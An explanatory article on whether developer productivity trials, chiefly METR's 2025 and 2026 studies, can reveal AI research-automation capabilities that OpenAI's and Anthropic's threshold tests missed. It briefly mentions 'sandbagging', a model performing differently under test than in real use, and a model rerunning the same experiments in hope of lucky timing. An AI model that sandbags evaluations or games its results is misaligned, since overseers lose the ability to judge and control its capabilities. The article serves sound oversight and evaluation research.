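# Developer productivity data as late evidence of AI research automation

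## What a missed capability is, and why productivity data might show it

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the work of building better AI systems. This work includes writing and debugging training code, designing experiments, running them on many specialized chips, reading the results and deciding what to try next. A model has AI research automation capability if it can do this work itself or greatly speed up the people who do it.

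OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, both treat this capability as a danger in its own right, alongside help with biological weapons. They worry about a feedback loop in which a model that speeds up research lets its makers build a stronger successor sooner, the successor speeds up research further, and new risks appear faster than anyone can check for them. So each company has set a threshold, a level of capability at which its policy requires stronger safeguards, and assesses new models against it.

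A missed capability is an ability that a model had when the company assessed it, but that the company judged absent or below the threshold. There may already be a real case. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, agreed with Anthropic's August 2026 report that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

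If a model can do more than its tests showed, the people who work with it every day should sooner or later get more done. Their work leaves records, so productivity data might show the missed capability afterwards. This evidence is indirect because the data describe people's output, not the model.

### The two thresholds

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, with 2024 as the baseline. This level requires tighter security. The "Critical" level means fully automated AI research, at which point OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has worked out adequate safeguards.

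OpenAI gives two alternative signs that a model is Critical, a "leading indicator" and a "lagging indicator". In economics, building permits are a leading indicator because they change before the economy does, and unemployment is a lagging indicator because it changes afterward. OpenAI's leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". An agent is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps by itself. In principle, a tester could detect this capability as soon as the model exists, before the capability has had its effect.

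A lagging indicator appears only after the effect has begun. OpenAI's lagging indicator is a model causing a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", and doing so "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives the example of a generation in four weeks, which implies that one normally took about twenty weeks. By the time this indicator is visible, the company has been progressing at five times its 2024 speed for months. The critique *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* estimates that about three years' worth of progress accumulates in the meantime.

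Productivity data are also a lagging indicator, since people's output rises only after they have the model. But the data should still change well before the length of a model generation does, which is much of their appeal.

Anthropic's threshold has changed wording several times. The text in force since July 2026 is version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and either of two findings is enough to meet it. One is that Anthropic's models could fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which the company takes to mean within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", and this is the one that matters most for productivity data. It has two conditions:

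- Anthropic observes, or expects, a doubling in the rate of progress of AI capabilities taken as a whole. The comparison is both with the rate it would otherwise expect and with the fastest pace it kept up, over at least three model generations, before AI contributed much to the research.
- It is plausible that automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling (as opposed to more staff or more chips), so that the trend looks likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

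In a footnote's example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, for a combined gain of 9×. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81×. The footnote distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, a difference that had confused readers. Anthropic (2026) explained in its log of changes to the policy that an earlier version could have meant either one, and that the April revision settled on progress.

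Anthropic's system cards, which report its tests of each new model, use a shorthand for the policy's threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the company does not observe a "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration." This wording is narrower than the policy, which also counts an *expected* doubling and requires only a plausible link to AI. A company that waits until it has observed a doubling and attributed it to AI will recognize the crossing later than its policy requires.

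### Uplift and speedup

Uplift is how many times more a person gets done with AI than without it. One can measure it by the time saved on the tasks done (speed uplift) or by the value of the work produced (value uplift). Researcher uplift is the factor by which one researcher's total useful output rises, including coding and all other work. Overall research speedup is the factor by which a company's AI progress accelerates, which depends on computing power as well as people.

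Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and spends half of them coding. A new model makes the coding five times as fast, so the uplift on coding is 5× and those 20 hours shrink to 4. The other 20 hours, spent reading, planning and discussing what to try, don't change. The old week's work now takes 24 hours, so in a full week the researcher produces 40/24 as much as before, a researcher uplift of about 1.67×. The company's research speeds up by less than that, because experiments also need chips and the company has no more of them than before. If progress grows with the square root of researchers' output, an assumption made only for this example, the overall research speedup is √1.67, or about 1.3×.

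So 5×, 1.7× and 1.3× can all be true of the same model at the same company, and only the last bears directly on Anthropic's doubling. Anthropic found a similar gap with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it assessed in April 2026. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), the technical staff Anthropic surveyed put their productivity at roughly 4× what it would be without AI. The company estimated the effect on overall progress at under 2×, and thought that reaching 2× this way would take a productivity uplift about ten times larger.

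### How the tests work, and how they miss

For several years Anthropic's main check was a suite of automated research tasks. Each task was a piece of technical work with a numerical score, and Anthropic equated certain scores with a number of hours of work by a skilled person. Anthropic used the tasks to rule the capability out, since a model that failed them presumably lacked skills that real research needs. Passing them left open whether a model could do real research.

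| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | Human-equivalent mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a kernel (a small, heavily used piece of code) | 190× | 399× | 300× = 40 hours |
| Speeding up language-model training code | 34× | 52× | 4× = 4–8 hours |
| Forecasting a time series (error, lower is better) | 5.8 | 4.55 | 5.3 = 40 hours |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot | 20.96 | 30.87 | 12 = 4 hours |
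| Writing a compiler for a new language (hard tests passed) | 65.8% | 77.2% | 90% = 40 hours |

Scores like these depend on how hard testers work at elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance out of it. On the kernel task, Opus 4.6 scored 190× with the standard scaffold, the software that wraps around a model and gives it tools and instructions. That is just short of the 200× that Anthropic equates with eight hours of human work. With an experimental scaffold, the same model scored 427×, well past the mark for forty hours, so testers who had only the first score would have underestimated what the model could do.

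Tests can also miss capabilities because of simpler mistakes. In a 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or prompting the model to reason step by step. It thought the risk of a large underestimate was low. While testing Mythos Preview, it also found a bug that had limited some models to a fifth of the text they could take in at once. It reran the Opus 4.6 tests, and the corrected scores did not change its earlier verdicts.

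Time limits can also cause a test to miss a capability. An outside group gave an early version of Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem, and the model rediscovered four of its five key insights, where Opus 4.6 had found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to do the same. The model missed the fifth insight partly because of a severe time limit, weak hypothesis testing and overconfidence. Anthropic therefore treats the result as a lower bound. A model might also hold back on its own. OpenAI has a research program on "sandbagging", where a model performs differently under test than in real conditions.

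All of these faults hide ability, but tasks unlike real research can also overstate it. The machine-learning problem had a clear goal and quick feedback, and it depended little on anyone else's code, which is the sort of work that current models do best. In biology, Opus 5 scored about as well as the stronger Claude Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated tests. Anthropic then had each model plan a 24-hour, $10,000 campaign to design 30 proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one attempt and nothing in the other, because it got stuck checking its own work. A test score can therefore overstate or understate what a model does in practice, and testers don't know beforehand which it will do.

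### Why daily use now carries weight

By April 2026, Mythos Preview had beaten the human-equivalent marks on every task in the automated suite except the compiler, and Anthropic wrote that the suite no longer gave any evidence that a model fell short of the threshold. By July, in the Opus 5 card, the suite's results played no part in the decision.

Anthropic relied on its staff's experience instead. They had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since February 24, about six weeks before the card came out. The main reason the company gave for judging the threshold uncrossed was that, in all this use, the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially the senior ones. The Responsible Scaling Officer made the judgment after talking with employees and watching how research was going. Anthropic conceded that the basis for it is hard to show to outsiders, but offered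 some examples of the model's failures. In one session, a user caught four factual errors in a tutorial the model had written. In another, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, most of them repeats of the same code in the hope of a lucky timing.

Anthropic also asked 18 employees about the model. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four more thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic suspected that both numbers would drop if it discussed the answers with those employees, as had happened with the previous model. Even so, the four answers illustrate how a capability can be missed, because a model may have an ability in April that becomes visible only in July, after its scaffold has improved.

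The company was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. It had warned in February that ruling out the threshold was getting harder and more subjective. Since then, its trend line of model capabilities had bent upward, which it attributed to human research.

When Opus 5 arrived in July, Anthropic treated usage figures as evidence in their own right. It reported that AI was speeding up its engineering more than its research judgment, and that its internal measures showed no jump with the new model. The company reasoned that staff would have adopted Opus 5 more eagerly if it had been a big practical advance on Mythos 5. This inference is fair only if people recognize a better tool within weeks and change their habits at once.

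Outsiders have begun to read such evidence differently. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 judged the model to be well below the company's human researchers and its effect on internal research to be in line with current trends, and reported that METR's testing was consistent with this. METR was by then partway through a much deeper review. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, describes how a small team spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's performance data, computing and staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. METR then called it plausible that the July models, which were older than Mythos 5.1, had crossed the threshold. Readers can't retrace the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October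 2026* (2026) discloses. Days later, Anthropic again judged that the threshold had not been crossed, this time for Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed and called such borderline decisions "a function of vibes".

Better evidence from daily use would rely less on impressions, and it comes in three forms. A randomized trial picks tasks at random to allow or forbid AI, then compares how long the two sets take. A survey asks staff how much more they get done with AI than without it. Telemetry is data that tools record automatically, such as the code that staff merge into the company's shared codebase, how long agents run and how much text models process.

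## The 2025 trial that found experienced developers slower with AI

A randomized trial is stronger evidence than a survey or telemetry that AI caused a change in speed, because chance decides which tasks allow AI. METR ran such a trial between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reported that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. Afterwards, they believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

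Becker and colleagues told recruits that they wanted to know when models might greatly speed up AI research and set off a feedback loop. They also gave reasons for timing people instead of testing models directly. An agent in a test can get stuck because of a trivial flaw in its scaffold, whereas a person working with the same model can help it past the obstacle. Tests also soon stop distinguishing between models, since a model that can make any progress on a task is often close to doing it almost perfectly. Speedup can keep increasing for longer, because even a weak model helps people a little and stronger models can help more until they replace people. A trial like this might therefore detect abilities that tests miss.

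### How the trial worked

Becker and colleagues recruited the 16 participants, all open-source developers, through professional networks, programming forums and the contributor lists of popular projects. Of the 51 people who filled in a first survey, they picked about 20 with long experience of their own project, and several of those dropped out. Participants had worked on their project for five years on average. The projects averaged about ten years old and 1.1 million lines of code, and included scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, and the main Haskell compiler. Participants were paid $150 an hour. The researchers decided against a bonus for each finished task because it might tempt people to split up their work or lower their standards.

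Each task then went through the same steps:

1. The developer listed real work for the project, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and split large items into pieces of about two hours or less.
2. The developer forecast how long each item would take with AI and without it.
3. The researchers flipped a simulated coin for each item to decide whether the developer could use AI on it.
4. The developer did the items in any order, usually while recording the screen.
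5. Another developer on the project usually reviewed the finished code and asked for changes. The participant made them, and reported the time spent before and after the review.

The 16 developers completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each, with AI allowed on 136 and prohibited on 110. The trial randomized tasks rather than developers, so every developer worked under both conditions. Otherwise, in such a small group, one unusually fast programmer could have skewed the comparison.

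Fixing the list of tasks before random assignment also matters because AI can raise the number of lines or changes a developer submits without more work getting done, for instance when the developer splits one change into three. Here the tasks were already defined, so the researchers could measure how long each one took.

On no-AI tasks, developers could use search engines but not generative AI. On AI-allowed tasks, they could use any tool they liked. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in chat and an agent that can search files, edit them and run commands. The researchers offered subscriptions and gave each developer a short lesson. The models were mainly Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were at or near the frontier that spring. Developers could ignore AI if they thought it wouldn't help, and they did so in about 16% of the AI-allowed tasks whose recordings the researchers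 analyzed. The trial therefore measured the effect of having AI available, which somewhat dilutes the effect of using it.

To estimate that effect, Becker and colleagues fitted this equation to the tasks:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

T is the time a task took. AI equals 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not. F is the developer's forecast of how long the task would take without AI, and ε is the variation the other terms don't explain. Logarithms turn percentage changes into sums, which suits tasks that range from minutes to many hours. β measures the effect of AI, since e^β is the ratio of time with AI to time without it for tasks with the same forecast. A β of about 0.174 gives a ratio of 1.19, or 19% longer with AI.

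The equation includes the forecast because random assignment happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI-allowed group. Developers had forecast an average of 116 minutes without AI for those tasks, and 106 for the others. By simple averages, AI-allowed tasks took 34% longer, but comparing tasks with similar forecasts reduces the slowdown to 19%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 2% longer to 39% longer.

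### Believed speed and measured speed

Becker and colleagues also asked outside experts to predict the result and offered to pay them for accuracy. On average, each group of experts wrongly predicted that AI would make the developers faster.

| Estimate | Change in time when AI was available |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, beforehand | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts, beforehand | −38% |
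| The developers, before each task | −24% |
| The developers, after the trial | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The developers estimated that AI cut their task time by 20%, a speed uplift of 1.25×. Their measured time was 19% longer with AI, an uplift of 0.84×. If METR had relied only on a survey, it would have reported an uplift of 1.25×.

The developers' forecasts tracked the actual times fairly well, with correlations of about 0.6, and they had some sense of where AI would help. AI did not slow them down on the third of tasks where they expected the largest savings, and the slowdown grew as the expected savings shrank. But they misjudged the overall effect of AI on their time by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19 divided by 0.80). That is an easy mistake to make, since a developer never does the same task both with and without AI and has to guess how long the other way would have taken.

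Screen recordings give some idea of where the time went. People labeled 143 hours of video in steps of about ten seconds, and the researchers kept 84 hours after excluding broken recordings, cheating, and recordings that didn't match the reported times. When AI was available, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. Instead they wrote prompts, waited for the model (about 4% of their time), and reviewed and cleaned up its output (about 9%). They were also idle somewhat more. The labelers took the shorter recordings first, so these shares may not hold for long tasks.

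### What could have caused the slowdown

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and judged five likely, ten unclear and six unlikely. They warn against leaning on any one of these verdicts, because splitting 246 tasks into subgroups leaves little data in each. The five likely causes are:

- **Over-optimism.** Developers were free to stop using AI whenever it slowed them down, so one would expect an effect of zero at worst. Developers who thought it was helping had no reason to stop. This would explain why the slowdown lasted, though not where the lost time went.
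- **Familiarity with the project.** The slowdown was larger on tasks that the developers rated as familiar. One developer, working with a feature for the first time, thought AI had saved three hours. Another said that on a specialized part of the code he maintained, "there is no way agent mode can do better than me."
- **Large, complex projects.** Developers complained that the AI made odd changes in other parts of the code, which they then had to find and remove.
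- **Unreliable output.** Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to the AI's code. One lost at least an hour trying to get AI to solve a problem, then threw the attempt away and solved it by hand.
- **Unwritten knowledge.** Maintainers know, for example, that a strange-looking line is there to keep old versions working. The model doesn't, and explaining it takes time.

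There is little evidence that lack of practice caused the slowdown. The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as the rest, and nobody seemed to improve over the first 50 hours. The one developer with more than 50 hours of experience was roughly 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second participant told the researchers he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed him down, and adding his tasks to the group with more than 50 hours reduces its speedup to about zero, so the evidence that long practice helps comes from one person's results.

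Developers' habits with AI may matter more than the hours they spend using it. In The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025), Quentin Anthony, one of the participants, recommends starting new chats often and setting a firm limit on time spent with a model, which would have spared his colleague most of that wasted hour. Anthony picks models by their strengths, such as Gemini for understanding code and Claude for debugging it. He also prefers to send prompts directly to the model instead of through a code editor, so he can control exactly what it sees.

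The models may also have been capable of more than the developers got out of them. A typical Cursor request uses at most a few thousand tokens, the small chunks of text that models produce. Becker and colleagues point out that running many attempts in parallel and keeping the best would use far more tokens and might work better. A trial with human users avoids some of the ways a test scaffold can fail, but it still has the elicitation problem, because it measures only what people got out of a model with the tools they had.

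It is unclear whether several other factors contributed to the slowdown. Some developers said they overused AI because they were in an experiment, although those who reported normal use slowed down too. Developers may also have done slightly more work on AI-allowed tasks, where they wrote more code, though that difference could be due to chance. Some may have accepted working more slowly because it was easier, since one said that working with AI "felt like less effort." After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor.

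The researchers found little evidence that their method produced the slowdown. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI were still 24% slower with AI. Labelers who watched 54 recordings of no-AI tasks found only three cases of developers using AI, at least one apparently by accident. For the same set of tasks, the slowdown was 25% when measured by recording length and 24% when measured by developers' own reports. Nobody had reviewed 27 tasks by the end of the study, so the researchers had to guess how long changes after review would take. When they assumed an hour for each unreviewed task in one group (AI or no-AI) and none in the other, the slowdown was 14% or 23%, depending on which group got the hour.

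### Why earlier trials found speedups

Earlier trials had mostly found that coding assistants made developers faster. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) tested GitHub Copilot, an early assistant that suggests code as the programmer types. In May and June 2022, the researchers hired 95 freelancers to write a toy web server, paid them more for finishing sooner, and randomly gave about half of them Copilot. Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average, 56% less than the 161 minutes the others took. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or GitHub, the companies behind Copilot.

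These freelancers also misjudged the effect, but they underestimated it, unlike METR's developers. They guessed that Copilot raised productivity by 35%. It cut the time from 161 minutes to 71, or by 56%, which means working 2.3 times as fast. Because the errors in the two trials were large and in opposite directions, subtracting a fixed amount from people's estimates wouldn't correct them.

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined three trials of Copilot that Microsoft, Accenture and an electronics manufacturer ran in 2022 and 2023. Each company gave a randomly chosen group of its developers access to the tool before the rest. Across 4,867 developers, Copilot users completed 26% more pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code that colleagues then review) a week. The standard error is about 10 points, so the 95% interval runs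 from roughly 6% to 46%. The estimate is noisy partly because developers were slow to try the tool. In the first two weeks at Microsoft, only 8.5% of those with access signed up. Accenture also abandoned a second trial when it laid off 42% of the participants. That trial's estimate was negative, though very uncertain, and including it would lower the combined gain to 21%.

Google's trial in the summer of 2024 was closer to METR's in that it timed experienced engineers. It gave 96 engineers the same task, adding a message-logging service to code they had not worked on before (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024, *How much does AI impact development speed?*). Engineers with Google's in-house AI features finished about 21% sooner, though the confidence interval was again wide.

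METR's developers did worse than those in earlier trials despite having more capable AI, so the difference must come mostly from the setting. Copilot in 2022 did little more than complete code, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor could search a project, edit it and test its own changes. If measured uplift depended only on the model's ability, the 2025 trial should have shown the largest gain.

The studies differed most in the kind of work developers did. A toy web server is a small, self-contained exercise, and Becker and colleagues note that the models had probably seen many like it in training. Google's task was more realistic, but the engineers were new to the code, so the AI could supply things they didn't know. METR's developers worked on projects they had known for years.

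The company trials show hints of the same pattern within a single firm. At Microsoft, Cui and colleagues found that developers with short tenure raised their output by 27% to 39%, depending on the measure, compared with 8% to 13% for those who had been there longer. Both this difference and METR's finding that AI slowed developers more on familiar tasks could be due to chance, but they point in the same direction.

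Pull requests are real work, but nobody fixed their number or size in advance, so a developer who splits the same work into more of them looks more productive. This could explain part of the 26% increase. Peng's and Google's trials avoided the problem by timing a fixed task, but both had to invent the task. Becker and colleagues argue that no earlier trial combined a fixed list of real tasks, developers who knew the code, and a model at least as strong as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023.

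The form of the tool may matter too, although none of these trials tested this. A developer can dismiss a suggested line of code at a glance, but using an agent means writing a request, waiting and carefully reviewing the result, which takes time even when the result is useless.

### Two ways to misread the result

In a blog post with the same title as the paper, one programmer complained of seeing plenty of "I told you so" from people who took the trial as proof that AI doesn't help. The programmer also said the result contradicted a month of personal experience with AI-assisted coding. Both reactions are natural but mistaken.

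The trial studied 16 developers working on code they knew unusually well, which is too narrow a sample to show that AI doesn't help programmers in general. Becker and colleagues say they have no evidence that AI fails to speed up most developers. They think their data are consistent with large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. They also expected better models to speed up developers even in the setting they studied, perhaps soon.

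The trial's small size and now-obsolete tools are good reasons not to use its 19% figure today, but they are much weaker reasons to ignore the gap between what developers believed and what the trial measured. Newer models change how much time people save, but there is no obvious reason why they should make people better at judging the saving. The blogger cited personal experience against the trial, but the trial showed that kind of evidence to be unreliable.

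METR thought the gap between the developers' estimates and their measured speed was a more robust finding than the slowdown. In an account of how it presented the trial, it wrote that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" was a much safer summary than "AI slows down developers". It suspected that the slowdown might not hold for other ways of working or for later models. The statistical evidence for the slowdown was also weaker, since the top of the confidence interval is close to no effect but still far from what the developers believed. Even if AI had made no difference to their speed, their estimate would have been wrong by 20 percentage points.

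METR considered centering its main graph on the phrase "Developers Overestimate Speedup" and leaving the slowdown in the background. Many of its researchers thought AI was advancing fast, and they worried that readers would take the slowdown as proof that AI tools are useless. METR put the slowdown in the title anyway because it trusted the measurement. This seemed especially important to METR because the result was in some tension with its earlier finding that AI agents could complete tasks that take people one to two hours. If METR was overestimating AI, downplaying the slowdown would have misled the public.

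The finding that people misjudge their speedup from AI looks solid across settings, but the evidence that they overestimate it comes mainly from the developers METR studied. The freelancers using Copilot underestimated their speedup.

### What the trial can show about a missed capability

Suppose a company tested a model in early 2025 and judged that it could not speed up technical work much. For expert maintenance of mature code, this trial supports that judgment fairly clearly. On the logarithmic scale of the equation, the interval of +2% to +39% implies a standard error of about 0.08, and a doubling of speed would be a change of 0.69, or nearly nine standard errors. The 16 developers were therefore enough to detect a large uplift, had there been one, but too few to tell a 5% effect from a 30% one.

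The trial is much weaker evidence about AI research. At least 40 of the 246 tasks were on machine-learning software, including GPT-NeoX, a library for training language models, but these were bug fixes and features that took a few hours at most. The trial left out reviewing other people's code and discussing its design, and nobody had to choose an experiment, wait for chips or work out what a surprising result meant. The outcome would have been the same whether or not AI helped with those things.

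Even on the work it covered, the trial could not rule out that the model was capable by itself. Becker and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with no human help, could often write the core of a solution to tasks on several of the same projects. The agents usually left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. So a direct test found this ability in the same months, and with the same model, for which the productivity data showed a loss.

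How much that ability matters depends on the question. If the maintainer needs as long to finish the agent's work as to do the whole job, the agent has no effect on progress, and a threshold that counts only that effect has rightly not been crossed. But the test is a better guide to how close the model is to doing the job alone, because the missing parts were mostly routine and a somewhat better model could add them.

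The slowdown is therefore only weak evidence that a test missed nothing. A large speedup would have been strong evidence that a test had missed something, because it is hard to see how a model could double people's speed without being able to do much of the work.

Repeating the trial with each new generation of models, on AI researchers' own work, could reduce the weakness. But trials like this get harder to run as the tools improve. Cui and colleagues report that Microsoft ended its Copilot trial early because developers in the comparison group had heard about the tool and wanted it. One of METR's participants said afterwards that he was unlikely to join another round because he didn't want to do half his work without AI. When METR tried to repeat the trial, many others felt the same way.

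## Why the second trial gave no usable estimate

METR began its second trial in August 2025. Ten of the original 16 developers came back, and METR recruited 47 new ones from a wider range of projects, some of them small or recently started. These 57 developers had a median of ten years' experience and supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. The procedure was the same as in the first trial, but during 2025 many open-source developers had moved to agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can keep working while the developer does something else.

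METR published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) judged the new data an unreliable signal of how much AI was helping, mainly because more developers had declined to take part in a study that made them work without AI.

### The raw results

| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% confidence interval | Speed uplift |
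|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84× |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22× |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04× |

The percentages are changes in the time a task takes, so a negative number means faster work. METR (2026) reports the second result as "a speedup of -18%", which sounds like a slowdown but means that tasks took 18% less time. Both new intervals include zero, so even without bias the trial could not have shown that AI saved time in either group.

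The 57 developers who took part in the second trial differed from those who stayed away, and they left out some of their work, so the trial gave no usable estimate. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, corrected posts that had announced an 18% productivity boost, pointing out that METR considered the data too compromised to support any such figure. The Next Web wrongly told readers that METR could not repeat its study because developers refused to take part.

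The returning developers' results suggest that AI went from slowing them down to speeding them up, but the change may not be due to progress in AI. On METR's logarithmic scale, the estimates from the two trials differ by a little over two standard errors if treated as independent, which is more than chance would usually produce. However, medical and economic trials of the same thing often get quite different results. A reanalysis of the first trial, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, finds that if the effect of AI varied that much, a repeat of the trial could plausibly find anything from 55% less time to 193% more, even with no progress in AI. Using ten of the same people should narrow that range, but the pay had changed, and so had the work that people were willing to submit.

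### How the comparison went wrong

The trial randomly assigned which tasks a developer could use AI on, but only after the developer had joined and listed the tasks. Developers' expectations of AI had already influenced whether they joined and which tasks they listed.

Developers who joined the trial had to give up AI on about half of the work they submitted. More developers than before said they wouldn't, even for $50 an hour on tasks they chose themselves. One who did join compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. Those who refused probably expected the most from AI. If their expectations were even roughly right, METR lost the developers with the largest speedups and its estimate was too low.

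METR had also cut developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made them less willing to work without AI. One developer in the second trial described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. If such a task is assigned to the no-AI group, the developer works 18 extra hours, for which METR would have paid $2,700 at the old rate but only $900 at the new one. Some skilled programmers would do that work for $2,700 but not for $900. METR thinks the refusals were mainly caused by rising expectations of AI, and that the lower pay contributed. Both changed between the trials, so nobody can tell how much each one mattered.

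Developers who did join could still hold back individual tasks, and 30% to 50% of them told METR they had done so because they didn't want to do those tasks without AI. This also biases the estimate toward too small a speedup. The same thing had happened to some extent in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes leaving out tasks that felt too important or daunting to attempt without AI. The participant also left out large, open-ended new work, where AI might have helped more, because it was hard to package for the study.

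In a made-up example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours by hand. With AI, the first six take 3.8 hours each and the other four take one hour each. All ten take 40 hours without AI and 26.8 hours with it, a cut of 33%. But the developer doesn't want to risk doing those four by hand and leaves them out of the trial. METR then sees only the first six, which take 24 hours without AI and 22.8 with it, and it measures a cut of 5%.

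Now a much better model comes out, which brings eight of the ten tasks down to an hour. The developer holds back all eight.

| | Tasks that AI helps a lot | Time for all ten tasks with AI | True change in time | Tasks submitted | Measured change in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 4 | 26.8 hours | −33% | 6 | −5% |
| Newer model | 8 | 15.6 hours | −61% | 2 | −5% |

The developer's true uplift has gone from about 1.5× to 2.6×, but the trial's estimate is the same both times. Real developers don't hold back tasks this thoroughly. If the developer had held back only three of the four tasks that the older model helped with, METR would have measured a cut of 15%. METR thinks that selection affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But that minority probably includes the heaviest users of AI, whose work most resembles work inside an AI company.

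Some developers submitted tasks but didn't finish them when they were randomly assigned to work without AI. One developer finished none of the no-AI tasks. In one respect this is worse than holding tasks back, because it happens after the random assignment and so biases the comparison even among the tasks METR saw. Suppose a developer forecasts four hours for each of two tasks. Without AI, one would take three hours and the other nine, and the developer gives up on the second. With AI, both would take three hours. AI halves the average time from six hours to three, but the recorded average is three hours either way. METR's adjustment for developers' forecasts can't correct this, since the two forecasts were the same. This bias, too, probably makes the measured speedup smaller than the real one.

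Agents also made time harder to measure. Suppose an agent runs for an hour, and the developer spends ten minutes writing the request and checking the result and the other 50 on a different task. Recording the full hour hides most of the time saved, while recording ten minutes leaves out the time lost switching between tasks. A developer running three agents at once could record three hours of work in one hour of the day. Overcounting makes AI look too slow and undercounting makes it look too fast, and METR can't tell from the reports which mistake each developer made. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives this problem, along with selection, as a reason the whole method is "now unreliable".

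METR considered a few other problems less severe. Some developers said that the quality of the finished work differed between the two conditions, such as in how many tests they wrote. If a task done with AI comes with more tests, part of the time goes to something the trial doesn't count. If the code is worse, the measured time saving is too large. Others said that they now chose different kinds of tasks to suit what agents do well. A developer might save a lot of time on such tasks without producing much more of value.

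Most of these biases lower the estimate, so METR considers it a probable lower bound on the speedup. Partly because of conversations with participants, METR believes that AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls the trial's data very weak evidence for how much more. The lower bound is only a few percent, so a company can learn little from it about the actual size of the speedup.

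### Looking for the missing speedup in the data

METR released the data, and an outside analyst looked in them for variation that the averages might hide. The estimated time saved was about 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. When the analyst let the effect differ between developers, the estimate for the most-helped developer was 25%. Finally, the analyst did a rough calculation, assuming that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the most-helped ones in the data, and got 20%. The analyst had deliberately made choices that favored a large speedup.

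So there is some hidden variation in the direction METR suspected, but it is fairly modest. This is only mildly reassuring, because the calculation fills the gap with tasks that developers were willing to submit. The developer who gave the example of going from 20 hours to two, a 90% cut, was describing tasks that never reached the data, so the 20% is not an upper limit.

### Why the method fails when it is most needed

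The second trial doesn't rule out a doubling of speed, even though the interval for the new developers, taken at face value, allows an uplift of at most about 1.18×. The developer in the made-up example had a true uplift of 2.6×, and the trial would have reported about 1.05×. Using the interval to rule out a doubling was more reasonable in the first trial, because fewer developers minded working without AI.

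This is a serious problem for detecting missed capabilities. If a company's tests have underestimated a new model, the people using it should find it surprisingly useful. They will then refuse to work without it, or keep the tasks it helps with most out of the trial. The comparison group shrinks, so this kind of randomized trial loses its ability to detect a large uplift at about the time one appears. METR expects the problem to get worse as models improve.

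If far more staff refuse to give up the newest model than refused to give up the previous one, something has probably changed, and the model is worth investigating. Noticing this doesn't require timing any tasks. But the refusals are poor evidence of how much the model speeds anyone up, because they only show what people expect from AI or how much they like using it. Most developers in the first trial kept using Cursor even though AI had slowed them down.

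### What could replace the trial

METR listed several other ways to continue. Some (surveys, usage data, direct tests of agents) don't use random assignment to AI. Three do, and they are mostly meant to prevent people from choosing which tasks they do without AI.

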